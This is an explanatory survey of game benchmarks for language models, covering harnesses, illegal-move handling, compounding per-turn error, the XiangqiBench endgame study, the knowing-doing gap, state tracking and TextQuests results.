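# Game benchmarks for language agents: what text, video, board and multi-agent games measure

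## What a game benchmark is and how one is run

A game benchmark is a test in which an AI system plays a game and is scored on the outcome. Programmers have tested machines on chess and other games for decades. More recently, they have begun testing language models, the programs trained on large amounts of text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model reads a description of the position, writes a move, reads the result and writes another move, until a player wins or the software stops the game.

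Many familiar tests of language models instead use static question answering, in which a model works through a fixed list of separate questions and each answer is scored separately. Examples are MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform run by the competition site Kaggle and Google DeepMind, gives two reasons for wanting something else. The best models now score so near the top that the scores barely separate them, and the questions may have leaked into the models' training text, a problem called contamination. Matches between models avoid the first problem because the opponents improve whenever the models do. They protect less well against contamination because the internet has many records of chess games.

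A further difference, which bears more directly on what a test can measure, is that a bad move in a game worsens the next position, while a wrong answer on an exam doesn't affect the next question. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interactive tests and training environments, draws this contrast between single-turn questions and multi-turn interaction, in which a model meets the consequences of its own errors and has a chance to recover from them. A test about a game can still lack this property. PokerBench contains 11,000 poker situations with solutions, and a model that answers them one by one is doing static question answering about poker. The ARC-AGI puzzle series has become interactive. Its first two versions gave the solver a few example grids from which to infer a rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the third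 version replaces these with interactive environments, the first major change of format since 2019.

### State, observation, action, result

The terms for describing play come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward. The state is the full situation in the game, and the observation is the part the player sees. They are the same in chess, but in poker the state includes the opponent's cards and the observation does not. The player chooses an action, the rules turn the old state into a new one, and the player receives a new observation. The player may also receive a reward, though in many games the only reward is the result at the end.

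Li and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step $t$, the game is in state $s_t$ and the player receives observation $o_t$. The player's policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$, which contains every observation, action and reward up to and including $o_t$. The game then draws its next state from $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. If the game has no randomness, one next state has probability 1. With several players, the next state depends on all of their actions.

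A language agent is a language model that plays a game by repeatedly receiving observations and choosing actions. The model keeps no record of the game between calls, so the software has to send it the history again at every turn, and designers disagree about how much to send. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a suite of six single-player games, sent the last 16 observations. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 1980s text adventures, sent the whole history, which could exceed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

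An episode is one complete play of a game, from the starting position to an end or a cut-off. Tic-tac-toe ends within nine moves. Phan and colleagues stop a text adventure after 500 steps because they found that longer runs bring little further progress. BALROG estimates that NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game it includes, takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns to complete. Sometimes the designers have to decide what counts as one play. In Game Arena's poker, an episode is 100 hands, and the model receives the record of all earlier hands. The designers wanted to see whether the model adapts to its opponent, and a single hand gives it almost no information about how that opponent plays.

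A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. In Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the August 2025 post that launched Game Arena, the harness also enforces the rules. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses the word more broadly for all the code around a model, including the code that calls its tools and manages its state. For games, it is useful to have a separate word, scaffold, for extra help such as a memory, a screen reader or a planning step. Public demonstrations of Claude and Gemini playing Pokémon relied on history summaries, pathfinding tools and notepads, which, as Phan and colleagues point out, makes it hard to tell how much of the play came from the model. The line between a bare harness and a scaffold is not sharp, however. Phan and colleagues' own suite excludes outside tools, but it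 saves the game at every step and lets the model return to any earlier point, which noticeably improved play.

### One turn of tic-tac-toe

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBENCH*, a suite of ten small games, publish the text that their harness sends, and tic-tac-toe is the easiest to follow. Suppose that the model plays X, that each side has moved twice, and that the board stands like this, with C for column and R for row:

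```
      C1   C2   C3
R1    X    .    O
R2    .    O    .
R3    .    .    X
```

The message to the model has four parts. The first is a general instruction that describes the model as a gaming agent that must pick one of the legal moves. The second gives the rules: the grid is three by three, three in a row wins, a full board without a line is a draw, and C1R2 means first column, second row. The third is the observation, which lists the opponent's moves so far (C2R2 and C3R1) and the model's own (C1R1 and C3R3). The model also gets the legal moves, here C2R1, C1R2, C3R2, C1R3 and C2R3. The last part specifies that the answer must be a move in angle brackets, which the model gives either immediately or after some written reasoning.

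This message doesn't include a drawing of the board, so the model has to work out the position from the lists of moves. *LLMARENA*, another suite that includes tic-tac-toe, prints the board as well as the free squares. The game and state are the same, but *LLMARENA*'s observation is probably easier to use.

Say the model replies with C1R3, the bottom-left corner. The harness extracts the move from the reply, finds it on the legal list and puts an X there:

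```
      C1   C2   C3
R1    X    .    O
R2    .    O    .
R3    X    .    X
```

The harness then checks for a completed line or a full board. Finding neither, it sends the opponent a message that lists C1R3 among the other side's moves. The move is excellent because it blocks O's diagonal and threatens to win in both the left column and the bottom row, only one of which O can block. The harness doesn't record the quality of the move. GTBench counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so the move affects the score only through the result of the game.

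If the model had answered C2R2, a square already taken, the harness would have had to handle an illegal move, and benchmarks do this in different ways. In Game Arena's chess, the model gets the position and the list of past moves but no list of legal ones. After an illegal move, it is told only that the move was illegal. It has three retries, and a fourth failure loses the game. In the same platform's poker, a second illegal action in a row is converted to a check or a fold. BALROG (Paglieri et al.) tells the model that its action was invalid, carries out a default action such as doing nothing or stepping north, and logs the error. An unreliable model therefore forfeits whole games under the chess rule but only a turn under BALROG's, so the two scores give different weight to reliability and good play.

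### Kinds of game

The meaning of a score depends on the number of players. In a single-player game, the difficulty comes from the game itself, and the score can be the share of the game that the model completed. In a game with an opponent, the same play may win or lose depending on the opponent. Duan and colleagues matched models against a player that moves at random, a search program that tries out many simulated continuations, and other models. *GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human opponents. In one of its games, Akinator, the model asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find out what object a person has in mind. The largest collection in the group, *TEXTARENA* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), had grown to 74 text games by publication, with 16 for one player, 47 for two and 11 for more than two.

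Games also differ in what the players can see. Chess is a game of perfect information because both players see the whole state. Poker has hidden information, meaning facts that affect the outcome but that at least one player cannot see. Researchers do not always label these games consistently. Duan and colleagues list Kuhn poker, a simplified poker played with three cards, under "incomplete information", but call it "imperfect-information" when describing its rules. Game theorists usually reserve "incomplete" for games in which players do not know each other's payoffs, such as sealed-bid auctions.

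Chance and hidden information often occur together, but they are separate properties. In Pig, a dice game in GTBench, both players can see the scores, and every roll is random. The iterated prisoner's dilemma has no randomness, but each player must choose before seeing the other's choice. When luck strongly affects the result, a few games reveal little about skill, so Game Arena had each pair of models play 20,000 hands of poker but only 40 games of chess.

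In most of the games in these suites, one side's gain is the other's loss. But in Hanabi, which LLMArena includes, two players build a shared score by giving each other hints, since each sees the other's cards but not their own. Bargaining games lie in between, because both sides want a deal but each wants better terms. Werewolf, the third game in Game Arena, sets two werewolves against six villagers who don't know which players are werewolves, so a player has to cooperate with some players and deceive others.

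Benchmark designers also choose how to present the game to the model, most commonly as text. BALROG offers most of its games both as text and as text with a picture. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) gives the model only the raw screen of 1990s games such as *Doom II* and a short description of the controls and the aim. Its main version runs in real time, so the game continues while the model generates its response. A Lite version pauses the game until the model responds.

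Finally, benchmarks differ in how much they explain the rules. GTBench includes them in every message. Game Arena's chess prompt leaves them out, on the assumption that the model already knows chess. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a handful of possible actions, without instructions, and has to find out by experiment how the game works and what counts as winning. The designers also avoid resemblances to existing games and keep most of the set out of public view. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents for unknown environments, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for evaluations by the organisers and 55 private ones for the competition.

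### The main suites

The eight suites in the table cover most of these combinations. "None" in the fourth column means the game has no rival player whose strength affects the score, though it may contain monsters.

| Suite and makers | Year | Games | Opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG (Paglieri and colleagues) | 2024 | Six single-player environments, from simple grid-worlds to NetHack | None | Progress from 0 to 100 |
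| GTBench (Duan and colleagues) | 2024 | Ten board, card, dice, auction and bargaining games | Search program or fixed strategy, random player, other models | Relative advantage from −1 to 1; Elo rating |
| GameArena (Hu and colleagues) | 2024 | Akinator, Taboo, Bluffing | Humans | Win rate, number of rounds, measures of step-by-step reasoning |
| TextArena (Guertler and colleagues) | 2025 | 74 text games | Other models or humans; none in solo games | TrueSkill rating |
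| VideoGameBench (Zhang and colleagues) | 2025 | Ten video games from the 1990s, three of them secret | None | Share of the game completed, by checkpoints |
| TextQuests (Phan and colleagues) | 2025 | 25 text adventures by the company Infocom | None | Share of checkpoints reached; separate tally of harmful acts |
| Game Arena (Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues) | 2025 launch, 2026 report | Chess, poker, Werewolf | Other models | Elo-style rating; poker winnings per 100 hands; rating by role in Werewolf |
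| ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation) | 2026 | Original grid games without instructions | None | Levels completed and actions used, against a human baseline |

GameArena and Game Arena are easy to confuse. GameArena is the academic benchmark in which people play guessing and bluffing games with a model, while Game Arena is the Kaggle and Google DeepMind platform on which models play each other. They share no games, and a model's result on one doesn't indicate how it would do on the other. Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev's *Game Reasoning Arena* (2025) is a third, separate project.

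### From chess programs to language models

For most of the history of machine game-playing, the player was a program built or trained for a particular game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. In the 2010s DeepMind trained neural networks on Atari console games, then built AlphaGo for Go and AlphaStar for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi with one method, but was trained separately for each. Cicero, which reached human level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, differed somewhat from these programs because it combined a language model with a strategic planner. When Google launched Game Arena, it conceded that specialised engines such as Stockfish would beat every leading language model at chess "without a doubt".

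Language entered game benchmarks through text adventures, in which the player types commands such as "open door" and reads the result. Around 2020, researchers used these games to measure language understanding and common sense. In 2021, a group led by Dan Hendrycks annotated such games to count an agent's harmful actions, and TextQuests builds on that work. Researchers then tested general language models without specially preparing them for the games. Early suites included AgentBench, with eight interactive environments, and SmartPlay, with six games ranging from rock-paper-scissors to Minecraft. Game Arena's 2026 report covers off-the-shelf models, accessed through their makers' public interfaces and used without fine-tuning or tools. The same models played chess and poker, and their rankings differed between the two games.

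## Why a right answer about a position does not show that a model can play

A tester can show a language model a chess position, ask for the best move, and compare the answer with the choice of an engine, a program that finds moves by searching through possible continuations. This is static question answering about chess. It is quick and cheap, and a model that fails at it probably plays badly too. The argument against relying on it concerns the opposite inference, from good answers to good play. It goes roughly like this:

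1. The questions are fixed, so they can leak into the text on which a model trains.
2. The grader scores each answer alone, but a player needs many good moves in a row.
3. The model never has to go on from a position that its own mistake created.
4. Nobody responds to the answer, but an opponent responds to every move.
5. Therefore a model can do well on questions about positions and still play badly.

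A right answer about a position does not show that a model can play, but good answers and good play may still usually go together. A model that chose the right move in every chess position it could reach would, by definition, play perfectly. This leaves the question of why a high score on a sample of positions shows so much less about how well a model plays.

### Objections to the premises

Leakage is the weakest premise, because it affects games too. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, took the 119 positions of their benchmark, XiangqiBench, from classical treatises on Chinese chess that also contain solutions. BALROG avoids the problem by generating a new dungeon or puzzle for each episode, so a memorised layout is of little use. But question writers can also produce new material. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First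 Exam*, wrote new questions and released only about a fifth of them. Leakage is therefore a reason to prefer new tests to old ones, whatever the format. Games have at most a small advantage, because play tends to depart from recorded lines.

Scoring answers one at a time looks like a more serious fault of question tests. If a model answers 99% of questions correctly, the tester can calculate how often it would get through a whole game, but the calculation relies on assumptions that tend not to hold in games.

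A question can start from the kind of bad position that a model's own mistakes lead to, but the question writer has to know which positions those are. A collection drawn from expert games will seldom include a position in which a player has just given away a queen for nothing, though weak players often reach such positions. The writer can find out which positions a particular model reaches only by letting it play.

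A correct move does not show that the model considered the opponent's replies. A move is best only if it holds up against every reply, so a model that finds it for the right reasons has taken the replies into account. But a familiar pattern on the board can suggest the same move without any thought about replies, and the grader sees only the move. The tester could ask for the full solution, but for a win that takes five moves, with three legal replies at each of the opponent's four turns, that solution has $3^4 = 81$ branches. For a whole game of chess, nobody could write it down. Playing the position out tests only one branch, but a strong opponent will tend to choose a difficult one.

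### The arithmetic of compounding error

Suppose that a model finds a sound move with probability $p$ at every turn, independently of what happened at other turns. Its chance of getting through $t$ turns without an error is $p^t$. For 99% accuracy and 100 moves, this is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of turns that a model can complete without error with probability $s$:

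$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per turn has an even chance ($s = 0.5$) of playing 69 turns without an error, compared with 693 turns for a model with 99.9% accuracy. On a question test, the two models would be less than one percentage point apart.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues offer it only as an illustration, and all three assumptions tend to be false in games.

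The 37% is the chance of a faultless game, but a player can make errors and still win. Many weak moves in chess leave a playable position, and the opponent may not punish them. If the model repairs half of its errors before they do harm, the harmful error rate falls to 0.5% per move, and the chance of playing 100 moves without a harmful error rises to 61%. In other games, a single error is final. In Boxoban, a puzzle in BALROG about pushing boulders onto targets, a boulder stuck in a corner can't be moved out.

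Errors also cluster, so the share of games played without a mistake can be higher or lower than it would be if errors were random. Suppose three models each choose well on 99% of turns, in games of 100 turns. The first errs at random and plays 37% of its games without a mistake. The second plays half of its games perfectly and is 98% accurate in the rest, so about 57% of its games are free of mistakes. The third is always right on 99 of the turns and always wrong on the remaining one, so it makes a mistake in every game. All three would average 99% on questions drawn from those games. The third case is plausible. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithmic tasks, found that once a model was consistently wrong on a single step, success became practically impossible. Taking a majority vote over several attempts didn't help, presumably because the attempts shared the error.

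Accuracy can also change within an episode. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn, they named one word, and the model added its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. If accuracy had been constant, that result would imply only about 95% per turn.

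The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models were just as prone to this, but models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected. One of these, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. So the effect mainly affects models that answer immediately, and it would be a mistake to assume that current reasoning models share it. The experiment also gives some support to the defender of static tests, because each altered history is a fixed prompt, although the researchers had to know what kind of error to insert.

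### XiangqiBench: winning positions that models fail to win

Chai and colleagues directly tested the gap between answering and playing in October 2026, using 119 endgames from xiangqi, or Chinese chess, a relative of chess that is also won by checkmate. In each endgame, the model plays Red against the engine Pikafish, and Red can force a win. The researchers confirmed this with Pikafish or, where Pikafish could not load the position, with a search restricted to moves that give check, and then reviewed every position by hand. The shortest wins they recorded take between 3 and 11 plies (a ply is one move by one side), with a median of 9, or five moves by Red. In 106 of the positions, Black could also force a win if it were Black's turn, so one slow move by Red can lose the game.

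Twelve models played each position three times under each of two conditions, for a total of 8,568 recorded games, or trajectories. In the main condition, the model saw the board and the legal moves after every move. It could also try out a line of up to eight plies on a copy of the board, supplying the moves for both sides.

The researchers stored the search's preferred first move for each position, so they could compare how often models found that move with how often they won the same games. In the main condition, models opened with the stored move in 26.1% of games, compared with 3.3% expected from random legal moves, but won only 4.2% of games. Scoring only the first move would have given a result about six times the win rate. It would also have hidden most of the difference between the two best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the stored move in 45.1% of games and GPT-5.5 in 42.9%, but Gemini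 won 22.1% and GPT-5.5 only 9.0%.

Models won only 13.9% of the games they began with the stored move, which a static test would have marked as correct. Some positions may have more than one winning first move, so a different move is not proof of an error. In practice this hardly matters, because models won only 0.8% of the games they began with any other move.

Wins also became rarer as the required line grew longer. The average win rate was 11.1% for wins of 5 plies, 6.1% for 7, 2.9% for 9 and 1.8% for 11. Each extra move by Red cut the win rate roughly in half, which is about what the compounding formula predicts for a model that finds the right move a little over half the time. But each move may also be harder to find in longer compositions, so length may not be the whole explanation.

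Allowing several attempts can also overstate how well a model plays. Researchers often report pass@3, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in three tries, rather than pass^3, the share that it solves all three times. Gemini won 46 of the 119 positions at least once, a pass@3 of 38.7%, but won only 7 every time, a pass^3 of 5.9%. Its overall win rate was 22.1%. If it had had that same chance of winning each attempt at every position, independently of the others, its pass@3 would have been 52.7% and its pass^3 1.1%. The actual figures are closer together because Gemini's wins cluster on certain positions, which the average win rate does not show.

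The models' own look-ahead was also unreliable. Of 6,749 trial lines that the software accepted, 32.3% stopped at an illegal move. Single moves were nearly always legal, but only 37.4% of lines of five to eight plies were legal throughout. In 1,677 cases, a model checked a legal line and then played the line's first move in the real game. In 49.3% of those cases, Black's reply differed from the one the model had assumed. Chai and colleagues point out that the assumed reply may have been just as good for Black, so the figure measures disagreement rather than bad analysis. Either way, the model has to find its next move in a position it did not examine.

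Trying out lines still seems to help. The two best models replayed positions they had already won at least once, this time without being able to try out lines. GPT-5.5's win rate fell from 39.7% to 25.4%. Gemini's fell from 48.3% to 33.3%, though with only 20 positions that drop could be chance.

The effect of adding an opponent is clearest in the 81 positions where Black threatens immediate checkmate. In 23.8% of the games from these positions, the model's first move did not address the threat and Black mated at once.

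Chai and colleagues disclose flaws in the study. Because of a software fault, the feedback always reported that no king was in check, even after a checking move. The fault probably didn't cause the low scores, because in a later run without it, the two best models did no better on positions they had won before. Pikafish also could not defend in two of the 119 positions, so a simpler program did. In the main condition, models won 39 of 72 games (54%) in those two positions and 139 of 4,212 (about 3%) in the others. The two positions may be easier, but a gap that large suggests that the defender's strength matters a great deal.

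In the other condition, the models saw the board only at the start, and the average win rate fell to 1.8%. This comparison is less informative because the instructions wrongly gave the standard opening as the starting position. About 70% of the models' illegal first moves would have been legal in that opening. When the two best models played again with corrected instructions and no further view of the board, their win rates fell much less. GPT-5.5 won 38.1% of games, compared with 39.7% with the board and all the tools, and Gemini won 41.7%, compared with 48.3%.

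### The knowing-doing gap

A model that plays a losing move in XiangqiBench may not know the right one. More strangely, a model can know that an action is bad and take it anyway. In 2024, Paglieri and colleagues described this failure, which they called the knowing-doing gap, in models playing NetHack, the dungeon game in BALROG. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly answered in a separate conversation that rotten food is very dangerous.

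To examine this, they asked seven models five questions about NetHack. One question was what happens when a player climbs the stairs out of the dungeon on the first level (the game ends at once). They graded each model by hand on whether its facts were right, whether it concluded that players should avoid the behaviour, and whether it avoided the behaviour in play. GPT-4o got all five facts and conclusions right. In play, it still ate rotten food and left the dungeon, though it avoided overeating and praying to an angry god. There was no verdict on its behaviour for the fifth question, about a wand. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered the overeating question wrongly but did not overeat in play.

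A question about rotten food alerts the model to the danger by mentioning it. During play, the model has to notice the danger unprompted, among a map, an inventory and dozens of possible commands. In BALROG's basic set-up, the model also had to choose an action without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-4o might have avoided the food if something had prompted it to consider the danger.

That explanation doesn't cover cases in which the model has just written down the right answer itself. In *VideoGameBench* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick noted that the door was to the bottom left of its character, then pressed "down" repeatedly and never left the room. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured the same failure in a bandit task, in which the player repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs are unknown. The instructions told the model to calculate a value for each option, equal to its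 average payoff so far plus a bonus for options seldom tried, and then to act on the result. Gemma 2 27B identified the option with the highest value in 89% of its written calculations. But according to Deb and Krishnan's summary of the finding in *STOCKTAKE* (2026), models then took the greedy choice, meaning the best of the options already tried, over the one they had just worked out to be optimal.

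An agent can also write down correct strategy and still play badly. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes an agent that lost a game 11 to 25 even though its long strategy notes included the correct principle that a move should leave the player able to keep playing after the opponent's best reply. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for a narrower problem, in which a model writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when it carries out the steps itself. An ordinary computer can run the algorithm instead, but that remedy isn't available for a principle like "don't get surrounded", which nobody has turned into code.

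Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure the gap from inside a model. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. From the model's internal activity they estimated its belief $\hat q$, the probability it gave to each possible state $s$. From its choices, they estimated the value $g$ that it placed on each state. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the gap for the action actually taken is

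$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

$R$ is how much worse the chosen action is than the best available one, judged by the model's own beliefs and values. Over 3,194 decisions, it averaged 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so reasoning reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. These estimates are rough because the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of new actions after reasoning and 29.2% before, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The clearest evidence is anecdotal and comes from three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway.

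For stronger models, the best evidence is *STOCKTAKE*, from July 2026. The agent manages an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, affect costs, and the agent sees only their symptoms. Each week it must write down what it believes is happening before it places an order. A score of 0 matches the cost of a simple rule that ignores the symptoms, and a score of 1 matches the cost of a program that computes exact probabilities from the same observations.

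Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each detected between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23. Two scored lower than the rule that ignores symptoms, even though they had detected the problems slightly faster than the other two. Some models ordered too little and too late, and some paid more for protection than it was worth.

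This may not be the same gap. GPT-4o could identify the right action for rotten food, which was to leave it alone. A manager who knows that a port is congested still has to work out how much to order, and in one group of scenarios the natural response, to stop ordering until the congestion clears, is the expensive one. The reference program also has the true probabilities of each change in the hidden conditions, while the models get only a verbal description. Deb and Krishnan have shown that recent models can make a correct diagnosis and still decide poorly, but not that those models could identify the better decision and failed to make it. Clear cases of that failure still come mostly from older or smaller models.

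### Can better questions close the gap?

A defender of static tests can accept much of this and propose to write better ones. Kelly and colleagues at Google published such a test, *Humanity's First Exam*, in November 2026. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variants. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout. The researchers tested 18 models and asked each question repeatedly.

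On a single try, the top five models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the share of groups solved consistently was 80 percentage points below the share solved at least once. These figures are weak evidence about easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had already failed it. But they show that a model can have a high accuracy score and still be quite inconsistent, and that a tester can detect this without a game.

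This weakens the case for having models play. Fresh questions deal with leakage, at least for a while, and scoring them in groups keeps one lucky answer from earning full credit. The difference between pass@3 and pass^3 in XiangqiBench likewise separates occasional success from consistent success, and asking about the first move repeatedly could have revealed something similar.

But the variants in *Humanity's First Exam* are fixed in advance, so they don't change with the model's answers. A tester could write follow-up questions that depend on the previous answer, but a chess test like that would amount to a game of chess. Kelly and colleagues used only single questions so that the results would reflect the model rather than its tools or harness.

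## State tracking: keeping a correct picture of the game

State tracking means keeping a correct picture of the current state from the history of observations and actions. Suppose that the player of a text adventure picks up a lamp, walks north and drops it. The lamp is now in the northern room, and the player should still know this many turns later, when nothing on the screen mentions it. One way to manage this is to keep an estimate $\hat s_t$ of the state and revise it after every turn, using the last action and the new observation:

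$$\hat s_t = U(\hat s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $U$ is whatever rule the player uses to update the picture. People do something like this. A language model has to rebuild the picture from the history at every turn, unless it wrote it down in an earlier reply.

Tracking depends on memory, since a model that no longer has the messages about the lamp cannot place it. Even with a complete transcript, the model has to combine three commands (take lamp, go north, drop lamp) to locate the lamp. Perception means reading the current observation correctly, which is easy for a line of text and often hard for a game screen. Planning means using the picture of the game to choose what to do, and a player may know exactly where the lamp is but never think of taking it into the cellar.

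### Board or move list

Whether a game tests tracking at all depends on the harness. Suppose that a chess harness sends only the moves so far: 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4. Bxc6 dxc6. White's bishop went to b5, a black pawn attacked it, the bishop took the knight on c6, and another pawn took the bishop. When Black attacks the bishop like this, White very often retreats it to a4, and a model that relies on familiar openings might now play that move. It would be illegal, because the bishop has left the board. Nothing in the list states this directly. It follows from two captures on the same square. Another harness might print the position, with White in capitals:

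```
8   r . b q k b n r
7   . p p . . p p p
6   p . p . . . . .
5   . . . . p . . .
4   . . . . P . . .
3   . . . . . N . .
2   P P P P . P P P
1   R N B Q K . . R
    a b c d e f g h
```

The best move is the same whether a model is given the current position or only the list of past moves, but only the list requires tracking. Game Arena's chess prompt supplies both, so it tests tracking very little. *Mystery Game Puzzles*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own AI benchmarks, requires no tracking because it contains 100 mid-game positions as text and asks for the single best move in each.

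BALROG is an intermediate case. According to Epoch AI, its harness describes the valid actions and the current observation at every step, for example that a key lies one step to the right and two steps forward. An agent can walk to a key in view without tracking anything, but it has to remember where the key was once it drops out of view. Since the harness keeps only the last 16 observations, an agent that saw the key 20 turns ago may fail only because the harness deleted that observation.

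### What the measures can isolate

Illegal moves are the easiest evidence of a wrong picture to collect, because the game software detects them automatically. In Chai and colleagues' xiangqi study, the models' trial lines were usually legal for a single move but not for five or more. The models could therefore apply the rules for moving pieces, and the longer lines more likely failed because the models lost track of the position as it changed with each move.

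In other settings, illegal moves are much weaker evidence of how well a model tracks the game. *Age of LLM*, a two-player strategy game described in The Aggregate Digest, requires every turn to follow a strict data format and silently discards illegal actions, so either a misplaced bracket or a mistaken belief about the map can lose the player a turn. A text adventure may reject a command because the word isn't in its vocabulary. CrucibleBench's *Old Worlds for New Agents* avoids this problem by using a small text world of 7 command types, 12 rooms and 14 items, in which an invented action is easy to recognise. If the harness lists the legal moves, as GTBench does, a model can avoid illegal ones by copying from the list.

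A low rate of illegal moves is also weak evidence that an agent is tracking the board. When five of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe are free, a player who ignores the board and picks a square at random will make a legal move 56% of the time.

Contradictions with established facts can reveal a wrong picture even when every move is legal. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Wong (2026) had models narrate interactive stories in 100 settings taken from film synopses, while the user tried to push the story off course. The models' rates of conflict with established facts ranged from 40% to 68%. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a survival rate of only 42% after 20 turns. However, a narrator that contradicts a fact may still remember it and be giving way to pressure from the user.

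Repeated visits and loops are easy to count from a log of positions but hard to interpret, because a model that returns to a room may be lost, out of ideas, or back for a key. They are stronger evidence that the model has lost track of where it has been when it also writes that it has never seen the room before.

Direct questions, such as "Where is the lamp?", come closest to measuring tracking alone, if the tester knows the true answer. Jericho, a software interface to old text adventures, can often read the answer from the game's internal data. *EMemBench* (2026) uses Jericho to test agents' memory of their own play. Asking during play can change the result, because a model that lists what it is carrying adds that list to its history and may then play better. Asking after play avoids this, but it tests what a model can recover from the transcript when prompted, which may be more than it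 used when choosing its moves. GPT-4o, for example, has died in games of NetHack from eating rotten food, even though it could say when asked that this is dangerous.

### TextQuests

TextQuests tests state tracking over much longer games than these examples, though only as one of the skills a model needs to succeed. Its 25 Infocom adventures include the three *Zork* games, *Wishbringer* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Phan and colleagues note that a game can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact actions. At each turn, the model writes a brief piece of reasoning and one command. The harness adds both to the full history but discards any longer thinking that came before them. A model that works out a map in its private thinking therefore loses it unless it copies the map into the brief reasoning.

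Each model plays every game with and without hints. In both conditions it gets the text of the printed extras that came in the original box, since some puzzles cannot be solved without them. With hints, it also gets the complete InvisiClues, Infocom's official hint booklets, which are often cryptic and aren't a walkthrough. For the dam in *Zork I*, for instance, they explain that the player needs the wrench to turn the bolt and must activate the control panel first, but the model still has to know where the wrench is.

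The score comes from checkpoints that Phan and colleagues placed at the essential puzzles and milestones. A game's score is the highest percentage of its checkpoints that the model had completed at any point in the run, and the final score is the plain average over the 25 games. The games' built-in points would have been a poor substitute because they often reward exploration. These are some of the 2025 results after 500 steps:

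| Model | Progress without hints (%) | Progress with hints (%) | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9 | 42.1 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 0 |

Without hints, none of the 22 models finished any game. A hint booklet nearly doubled GPT-5's progress, even though it doesn't show where players are or what they are holding, which suggests that much of the failure was in solving puzzles. Errors in tracking the game state and misread hints may account for some of the remaining failures. Longer runs of 800 steps without hints helped a little, raising GPT-5 to 41.2% and GPT-5 mini to 21.1%.

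The transcripts provide direct evidence of tracking errors. As the history grew, models often treated an item as picked up when it wasn't, or walked in circles. In *Zork I*, they misidentified where they had dropped a matchbook, giving the Studio instead of the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then had trouble getting down, although they only had to reverse the directions recorded in the history. Phan and colleagues also report that all the leading models had trouble with the maze in *Zork I*. The maze is harder than the cliff because many of its rooms share one description, so players can't tell from the text alone which room they are in.

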